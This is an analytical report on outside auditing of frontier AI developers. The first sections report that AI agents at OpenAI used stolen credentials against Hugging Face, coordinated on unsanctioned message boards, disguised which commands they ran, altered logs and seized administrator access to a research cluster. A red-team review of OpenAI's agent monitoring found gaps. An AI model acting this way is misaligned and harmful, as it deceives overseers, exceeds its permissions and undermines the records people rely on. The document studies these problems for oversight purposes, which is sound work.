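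GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had evaluated in June, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The activity came mainly from a model that OpenAI had kept for internal use, so audits covering only models due for release would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, over a month before METR published its reassurance about the company's monitoring.

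### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, which took no payment, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

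Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone contain as much text as 10,000 novels. Each investigator would have had to read more than 550 novels' worth a day to finish them during the visits. Instead, the investigators had AI models do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI supplied, or about $300 per transcript. The total is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire basic audit of a frontier company, including staff.

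The investigators depended on OpenAI for speed as well as money. Hall and Thompson report that each time they asked, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. A less cooperative company could have handed over every document but kept the limit at 40 million, leaving the investigators a tenth of the reading capacity they ended up with. Auditors should agree on computing capacity with the company in advance, as part of the terms of their access.

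A more worrying problem was that the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to try to trick Hugging Face, an AI reader didn't clearly describe this as malicious. The investigators had a second AI reader check, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had received approval "from the board", which was the agents' own message board.

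The investigators did most of the reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. Hall and Thompson later published error rates for AI readers, but these come from other transcripts, so they don't establish how accurate the readers were here. The investigators could have tested this by adding a few dozen doctored transcripts, each containing a clear violation, and counting how many the readers described correctly. They had little time to do so, because the investigation was initially planned to last only two days.

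Some of the evidence was also false. In more than 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Greenblatt says the examples they saw were all simple tests that were easy to notice. Any subtler cases would be missing from that count. Agents also altered some activity logs, though apparently not the ones OpenAI used to produce the transcripts. An auditor of AI agents needs to know where each record came from and whether an agent could have changed it.

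### What the inquiry left out

The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

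Nearly all the inquiry's data ended on 13 July. Platformer quotes OpenAI's admission that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. This access was outside the inquiry's scope, but it may be the most serious part of the episode, since agents that control a company's computers could interfere with the records an auditor relies on.

By contrast, redaction seems to have done little damage. In the report's opening, as reposted by beSpacific (2026), METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The inquiry's scope therefore limited it much more than the redactions did. Even an accurate statement about redactions can give readers too favorable a view of what the auditors could examine.

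In late August OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. The company's own report on the incident drew partly on the inquiry, but the investigators didn't see that report before publication, check its claims or assess the changes. The inquiry was therefore a good test of whether outsiders can reconstruct what a large group of agents did, but it didn't test whether they can get a company to fix the cause.

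METR had called for a more regular process the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, before the inquiry reported. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including how training produced the agents' motives. According to The Decoder, METR ideally wanted independent researchers to conduct these investigations, or at least review them. METR's pilot in early 2026 had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

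### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring

While the Hugging Face inquiry was under way, OpenAI let two other outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the system it uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August.

The examiners could see OpenAI's internal code, the monitoring system's instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their main questions were how much of the agents' work the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. They found new vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

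In June, METR took some comfort from OpenAI's monitoring without being able to inspect it. A month later, reviewers who could inspect it found problems that OpenAI hadn't known about, which shows what deeper access can add. The result doesn't show that the monitoring was unusually poor, because any capable team with this much access would probably find something.

Keeping the details private makes sense, because a public list of gaps would help attackers and might end up in the training data of the models being monitored. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has closed the gaps. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, when changes were already in progress. OpenAI could address both problems by inviting two different reviewers to examine the new version, without showing them the 61 pages, and publishing only how many of the original vulnerabilities remain.

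### Three dismissals

Deep access also depends on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

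ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts from a week later. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

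The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could share something that company policy forbids, and a company could enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't say which account is closer to the truth without knowing what the three shared or what the policy allowed.

The dispute could make future audits less informative, largely regardless of who is right. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. An engineer who has followed the story and is now invited to meet an auditor has a good reason to say as little as possible. The auditor might not notice, because an engineer who is holding back can sound much like one who has nothing to report.

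A written rule would help if it told staff plainly what they may discuss with an auditor and whom to ask when unsure. A company could test such a rule by giving 20 employees the same ten invented auditor questions and asking which they would answer. If the employees disagreed on half the questions, the company would need to rewrite the rule before any auditor arrived.

### Four levels of assurance

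The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* help compare these examinations because they rank audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the lowest level the best that existing audits had achieved, and they recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors at this level can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more non-public information and an examination of the whole company, and Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading developers to reach it soon.

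The emphasis on the whole company is well founded. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which auditors examine one component and draw conclusions about the organisation. The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the danger. Even if all its conclusions about that model were right, they would provide little information about the risk from an internal model working alongside it.

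The Hugging Face inquiry doesn't fit neatly into any level. The investigators worked on site and had access to raw reasoning, which is more than most evaluators had in 2025. But they had only six days, and OpenAI supplied the transcripts. If the company had held back the 50 worst, the investigators could have noticed only from traces elsewhere, such as messages on the board from agents whose transcripts were missing.

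Brundage and colleagues propose that the leading companies work with auditors, researchers and governments on early pilots of the third level and later the fourth, which auditors would need to catch deliberate concealment. They also want philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research into making such audits feasible and affordable. One of these pilots could usefully test whether auditors notice a missing batch of transcripts. A few senior people at the company could withhold the transcripts and give an outsider a sealed list of them. The auditors would know that such a test might happen but not whether it had.

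They also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. METR's reassurance in June assumed that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour than it had already reported. Under this proposal, the reassurance would have lapsed in July without anyone having to work out whether it still applied.

### The next round at OpenAI

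OpenAI is now trying longer examinations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their overseers) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models). The table compares two of these pilots with the examinations OpenAI has already hosted.

| Examination | Outside staff and time | Subject | Main limit |
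|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry | Three people, six days on site | Agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July | Safeguards, the security breach and repairs were out of scope |
| Review of monitoring | Two people, three weeks | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents | The full report stays inside OpenAI |
| Transluce pilot | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
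| Apollo Research pilot | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight of themselves or their successors | Access only within agreed rules |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

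Under the published terms, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That committee will receive the complete findings.

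The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. An internal model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The committee might act on the finding, but nobody outside OpenAI would know whether it had.

Transluce has also negotiated the right to request more access as its work proceeds, and it will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Other auditors should seek the same term. Audit reports usually omit refusals because they cover only what the auditors saw. Future auditors could use a public list of refusals when negotiating their own access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly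 the conditions and limits of its work.

Longer stays could bring auditors too close to a company's staff, a risk that six days didn't carry. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards, the law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A six-week pilot is probably too short to show whether this happens. Apollo Research's four months might be long enough for some friendships to form, and its team has already worked with OpenAI on several studies. That experience should help the team spot problems sooner, but it may also make them more reluctant to embarrass their hosts.

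### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The most systematic evidence so far is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, judged by the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 met a stricter test for significant risk.

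The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if it was concrete, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

This definition is strict, so companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of serious problems that count as unanswered. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid drawing attention to it, or might already have been working on it. If OpenAI repaired every vulnerability in the 61-page report but never mentioned the reviewers, the repairs wouldn't count. A response that did count may also have failed to fix the problem. The Belfer Center measured whether outsiders can see a company respond, and outsiders deciding whether to trust the company have the same limited view.

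Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and had taken binding action in only one case. The oldest findings date back more than three years, though some may be too recent for a law to reflect them.

Most of these evaluators had no standing arrangement with the company and could only publish their findings. The Belfer Center compares them with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. A voluntary pilot can test most of these procedures without a new law. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. That assessment could start by listing the pilot's findings and what OpenAI has done about each.

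## How are AI audit duties being phased in by law and by agreement?

Every outside examination OpenAI has hosted has been voluntary. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California is preparing a supply of auditors before requiring any audits, and Virginia began with a study. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors within weeks. The European Union has postponed part of its AI law, but it has several years' experience with yearly audits of large online platforms.

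When lawmakers delay an audit duty, often describing the delay as time to prepare, they learn about audits only if somebody conducts or at least rehearses them in the meantime and reports the results while the rules are still easy to change.

### Illinois: a year of filings, then an audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

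The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In 2027 the largest developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming their main owners and contact people, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Whistleblower protections also begin that year. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours presumably does too, since the law gives no later date for it.

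Two duties start on 1 January 2028. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must hire an auditor to check whether it complies with the law and follows the framework. Because California already requires the largest developers to publish similar frameworks, it matters less that an auditor who starts that January could be checking promises made only a few days earlier.

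A bigger problem is that, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lawmakers could receive the first review of the audit regime before anyone has completed an audit. The agency's first report on how the law is working, with any recommended changes, is due on 1 January 2029. A company must hire an auditor every year and publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and have nothing to publish until well into 2029. The agency's later reports don't have to discuss audits either.

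### What an Illinois auditor may see and publish

An Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the law. But the company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These restrictions could severely limit an audit. The Hugging Face investigators relied on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and an Illinois auditor could do the same only if the company agreed.

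The law also doesn't mention interviews, though Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people. The word "materials" might cover a model, but it would be hard to apply to an engineer. The whistleblower section in the Illinois General Assembly's text protects certain safety staff who take serious concerns to state or federal authorities, to their superiors or to colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't list the company's auditor. Other laws may protect these employees, but after the dismissals at OpenAI, staff will probably want the auditor named.

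The company makes the redactions itself. It may remove trade secrets, anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law requires it to withhold. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version, and if they ask for the report, the law again gives them access "with redactions". So the official who would have to sue over an improper redaction has no clear right under this law to see the removed material.

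A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a company comparing only these amounts might skip it. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces the same penalties, which gives its lawyers good reason to keep the framework vague.

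A rehearsal in 2027, which the law does not require, could expose several of these problems. A company could volunteer to let an auditor work for two weeks under the strictest restrictions the law allows, and the auditor could list every question that went unanswered. The emergency management agency could then try to decide from the redacted report alone whether the company had complied.

### California: auditors before audits

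California has required safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers since 1 January 2026, when most of SB 53 came into force. The initial proposals would also have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law left them out.

On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two more laws: SB 813, which deals with standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two as working in tandem. Together with SB 53, which already gives auditors promises to check, they could form most of an audit regime, but none of the three requires developers to be audited. SB 813 states that it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and the Office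 of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary.

The California law *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how it would suspend or remove these auditors. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature, though the law sets no date for that report.

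*SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) shows that an earlier version would have given the work to a new state commission. The final law gives it to an existing agency, which is cheaper and quicker than setting up a new body, but the agency may have less expertise of its own. The agency must review its criteria regularly and can revise them without a new law. This is the most useful feature of the Californian approach, because the agency could correct a bad criterion in months.

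But working groups mostly produce opinions. New York held two rounds of public comment on its rules for hiring software and still adopted a definition that employers could easily avoid. The agency would learn more if it gave every applicant the records of the same fictional company, with a dozen planted faults, and compared which ones each applicant found. SB 813 requires applicants to describe their qualifications and methods, and the agency could probably add this test to its application requirements.

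Developers may want to be audited even though they don't have to be. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court may consider that the system passed a recognised audit, although this doesn't settle the case. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to hire an auditor, but not necessarily to choose a strict one.

### The auditor register

AB 1405 applies later: from 1 January 2029, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct audits of the AI controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft would have applied this rule from 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the drafts and the final text, which differ in more than their dates.

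One draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. It would not cover an auditor who expected an offer the week after the audit ended. The leaks to KPMG involved inspectors who hoped to work there, so the longer ban seems worth having.

The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but the law doesn't make clear whether it may do so without a report. Officials enforcing New York's Local Law 144 were unsure of the same thing and rarely acted on their own initiative. Lawmakers could easily fix the wording in 2027, but by 2031 they would be much more likely to overlook the problem.

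California's law usefully requires an audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. Illinois only requires the report to describe the methods and the information reviewed. California auditors must also explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. They could satisfy this by making no such claims, so the agency would do better to require them to report measured miss and false alarm rates.

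California will have some evidence before then. The state's emergency services office will publish anonymous summaries of safety incidents each year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Both will help the state decide whom to audit and what to look for, but they can't show whether the auditors do their job well.

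### Virginia's $25,000 question

A Virginia bill would originally have let auditors apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but legislators turned it into a study. The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do and what a system of recognised auditors would cost. The commission was to examine licensing only if it first recommended such a system. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

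This order makes sense because licensing people to measure something is pointless if nobody knows how to measure it. It is also easier for the state to decide to do nothing after a study than after an agency has hired staff and collected fees. But the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) shows that the study had a budget of $25,000, about a twelfth of the lowest estimate for a basic audit of a frontier company. That was enough for the commission to read and hold meetings, but not to try anything out.

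The delay has already been useful in one way, because under the original bill Virginia's technology agency would now be responsible for deciding which AI auditors were competent. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that a state watchdog criticised the agency in October, finding that Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks.

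It's less clear that a negative answer from the study would have stopped anything. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reports that Cliff Hayes, the bill's chief sponsor, was already saying in mid-October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Hayes may not have meant licensing auditors, but the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill early that year if the study goes as intended.

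### Europe's moving dates

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit of these developers, though a voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases.

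The year without fines was potentially a good trial, because companies had real duties and officials could find out which parts of the paperwork were useless before anyone could be fined for a mistake. However, the fining powers took effect on a fixed date, regardless of what officials had learned by then.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. Under the proposal, the rules would have applied a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

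That was close to a gate, since the rules would have waited for a condition and not just a date. In the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can delay the rules by dragging out work on the standards. But the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing or are poor.

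Spain set up a regulatory sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the EU's AI Act was final, and admitted 12 high-risk systems to it in 2025. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisor published 16 guides, based partly on this work, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. The sandbox's main lesson was that firms needed the Act's general requirements broken down into steps and checklists. That lesson is valuable for helping willing firms comply, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor would catch a dishonest one.

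Under the original timetable, most of this kind of learning would have come too late to use. The AI Act gave every member country until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox, the same day the high-risk rules were to apply, so a country that opened one on the deadline could not have used it to prepare anyone for those rules. The postponement gives countries more than a year to use what they find, although that wasn't its main purpose.

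### Platform audits that started before the rules were ready

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The first companies' duties began in late August 2023. The Commission adopted its detailed rules for auditors about two months later, in October 2023, and the first audit reports came out in late 2024.

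The first audits were hard to compare. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. But auditors had few agreed benchmarks for judging whether a platform had done enough, and they often relied on the platform's own definitions. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors had an understandable reason to avoid contradicting the regulator, but this left readers with the least information about the Commission's main concerns.

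A pilot with two or three platforms would probably have exposed both problems, since they arose in ordinary audits and didn't depend on anyone cheating. But it would have delayed the first full round, and the Act already allows audits to be improved once they are under way, because they are repeated every year and the Commission can change the audit rules without amending the Act.

The Commission can also check the auditors, because it investigates platforms itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included misleading verification badges. Anyone could compare the auditors' published verdicts on those duties with the Commission's. This would be a rough version of the re-checks in Gujarat, but the cases aren't a random sample because the Commission chooses which platforms to investigate.

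Illinois could usefully copy another part of the Digital Services Act. If an audit isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, and it must later publish this response with the audit. Illinois auditors may make recommendations too, but the company doesn't have to answer them. That seems a bad omission, given how seldom the Belfer Center found a public response to serious findings about AI models.

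### The White House accord: auditors first, standards later

Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. The six companies in the White House accord allowed themselves four weeks to hire an auditor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the September agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies added dates on 3 December, which Stan lists:

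| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

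None of these commitments covers finishing an audit or publishing the auditor's findings. The last one is also worded more weakly than the rest, because a company that commits only to "aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date without breaking the commitment.

Hiring the auditor before the standards exist can be reasonable. An auditor who sees a draft can point out that a standard is too vague to check, which is much easier to fix then than later. But someone who helps write a standard may be reluctant to find fault with it afterward. California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, and the accord's companies could adopt the same rule now by using one firm for advice and another for the audit.

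Six companies will be looking for auditors in the same month, but very few people are qualified to do the work. The companies may settle for whoever is available, or for a large accounting firm that knows how to run an audit but has never examined a frontier model.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the voluntary accord legal force. This would matter in Illinois, where a company can comply with the state's law by following a federal one, provided the federal one requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord almost certainly doesn't qualify today, because it requires nothing. A binding version might qualify, and companies would then have good reason to lobby for the least demanding audit that still counted as equivalent.

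### Which delays can teach anything?

| Regime | First step | First binding audit | Review point | Who can change the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Company filings and fees, January 2027 | Duty starts in January 2028, with no date for finishing | Yearly agency report from January 2029 | The state legislature |
| California | Safety frameworks and incident reports, January 2026 | None | Yearly review of definitions from 2027, and regular review of auditor criteria | The Government Operations Agency for auditor criteria, the Legislature for duties |
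| Virginia | Study due in November 2026 | None | The study itself | The General Assembly |
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, February 2025 | No yearly audit of developers | Full evaluation by August 2029 | Parliament and national governments, with the Commission for some details |
| EU Digital Services Act | Duties for the largest platforms, August 2023 | First reports in late 2024 | Full evaluation by November 2027 | The Commission for audit rules, Parliament and national governments for the rest |
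| White House accord | Hiring auditors, December 2026 | None, since the accord is voluntary | Board committee meetings planned by the end of January 2027 | The companies and the White House |

The Digital Services Act has produced the most evidence about auditing because it is the only one of these regimes under which auditors have completed a full round of required audits, although nobody designed its first year as a trial. California's preparation could also be useful because its agency can revise its criteria in response to what it learns, but the agency is currently set to learn mainly from meetings.

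In 2027, Illinois will test its forms, fees and perhaps its incident reports, but audits are simply delayed. Postponing the EU's high-risk rules also mostly delays them without testing them, though countries with sandboxes can use the extra time. Virginia's study did try to find out whether to go ahead, but it was too small to include an experiment.

The accord may serve as a trial for Illinois's audits, though the state didn't plan one. Auditors will be working inside several of the same companies during 2027, while Illinois lawmakers can still amend their law before its audits begin. The state could ask those companies and their auditors what each auditor requested, what the company refused and how long the work took. AB 1405's list of gaps in access would be a good basis for the questions. Nobody would have to answer, but a company that expects a compulsory audit in 2028 might do so to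 influence the rules.

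## Why can a pilot succeed and the full institution still fail?

Even if the six companies' voluntary audits go smoothly in 2027, the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could go badly. Different people may run them, and companies that would never have volunteered may have to take part. A bad finding could cost a company a lot of money. By then the companies will also know more about what auditors look for, and the models will be newer.

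### The same contract under two employers

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on short contracts outside the civil service. Trials in several countries had found that such teachers improved pupils' results at low cost, partly because a school could choose not to renew a bad teacher's contract. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a scheme that worked when a charity ran it would also work when the government ran it.

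They randomly divided 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher, another got a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, and the third got one through the Kenyan branch of World Vision, an international charity. The contracts and the timetable were the same for both. The teachers started in June 2010, and pupils took maths and English tests in October 2011.

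World Vision's teachers raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to roughly the 57th percentile. The ministry's teachers had no detectable effect. The ministry's schools happened to have somewhat higher scores at the start, and the estimate for them depends partly on how the analysis adjusts for this. But the gap between the two employers is hard to dismiss. Both filled their posts at nearly the same rate (88% of schools for the ministry and 86% for World Vision), and differences between the teachers explain little of the gap.

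The ministry made fewer monitoring visits than the charity World Vision and was slower to pay salaries, though only the late pay was clearly linked to worse results. World Vision didn't normally work inside schools, so experience in education doesn't obviously explain the difference either. If Kenya had tested only World Vision's version, it would have had a careful, randomised and successful pilot that wrongly predicted how the ministry's version would perform.

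The same could easily happen in AI oversight. METR and other specialist non-profits have carried out many of the early examinations of AI companies, but in Illinois the auditors may be commercial firms, and a state emergency management agency will receive their reports. The remedy is to let the future operators run part of the pilot. METR and an accounting firm could examine the same company's records separately, and the Illinois agency could then try to use both reports. This would show whether the procedure works only when specialists run it, but not whether the agency would keep up the effort after the pilot ended.

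Researchers can also use a trial to look for a design that still works when the operator changes. Bold and colleagues varied the pay, the method of hiring, and whether parents and staff on the school's committee were trained to supervise the teacher. Higher pay combined with a trained committee raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations, although only 16 schools had that combination. The government didn't adopt the most successful features when it expanded the scheme.

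### Volunteers with little to hide

Suppose a law will eventually cover 20 companies, and four of them are hiding a serious incident. If 12 of the 16 honest companies volunteer for a pilot but only one of the four hiding an incident does, 8% of the 13 participants will be hiding one, compared with 20% of the companies the law covers. The auditors' miss rate will probably also look too low, because they will have dealt mostly with people who answer their questions.

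Even if every company takes part, as all six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to do, each can still steer auditors towards its tidiest records and most cooperative staff. A randomised trial may have a similar selection problem. Bold and colleagues drew schools at random within each district, but the ministry and World Vision had chosen the districts, partly based on where World Vision had offices.

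Governments could respond with compelled samples, where the regulator chooses what to examine and the company must provide it. With so few frontier developers, it makes more sense to sample records than companies. For example, auditors could draw 30 days at random from the past year and ask for every internal incident report from those days. If the company had incidents on 20 days that year, the sample would have about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If it had only one incident, the chance would be only 8%, so sampling is much better for estimating how common problems are than for finding the worst one.

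A voluntary pilot can include random sampling if the company agrees to it before anyone knows which dates will be drawn. If the company refuses, the organisers at least learn something from the refusal. But random sampling doesn't help if the company never recorded the incident.

To test whether auditors can cope with resistance, the organisers need a hostile participant. A volunteer company could appoint a few employees to conceal a planted incident throughout the trial, within agreed limits, while the rest of the staff behave normally. The British hosts in the 2010 warhead exercise put up a milder form of resistance by putting security ahead of helpfulness. Auditors who find the incident have shown that they can cope with some resistance. The test is still easier than a real audit, because employees playing a part aren't protecting their jobs or bonuses and will stop when the organisers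 tell them to.

### When a finding costs money

Auditors in a rehearsal never have to decide whether to hold up millions of dollars in sales. If a new model would bring in $1 billion in its first year, each day's delay postpones about $2.7 million in sales. That is several times the estimated price of a basic audit and more than the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first missed audit. An auditor who wants another week to check a worrying result would postpone about $19 million in sales.

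In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes. This reflects well on Anthropic in this case, but it is weak evidence that the veto is harmless, because a company has little reason to use a veto until a review threatens something it badly wants. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

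Opposition can also depend on the size of a scheme. Kenya's national teachers' union had less to fear from the 128 contract teachers in the trial than from the 18,000 the government planned to hire nationwide, and the national plan provoked organised resistance. The union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of the government's new teachers. Bold and colleagues think the dispute made the ministry's contract teachers doubt that their jobs depended on performance, though they present this explanation more tentatively than the test results. They found no such effect among World Vision's teachers.

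Political pressure also led the ministry to act before the trial was finished. It hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers had started work and a year before the final tests. In September 2011 it made them permanent, which ended the temporary contracts that were supposed to make them work harder. The rush made the trial more informative, because the researchers could see how the scheme performed during a real political fight. An AI pilot that finishes before companies expect a law won't show how the institution performs during such a fight.

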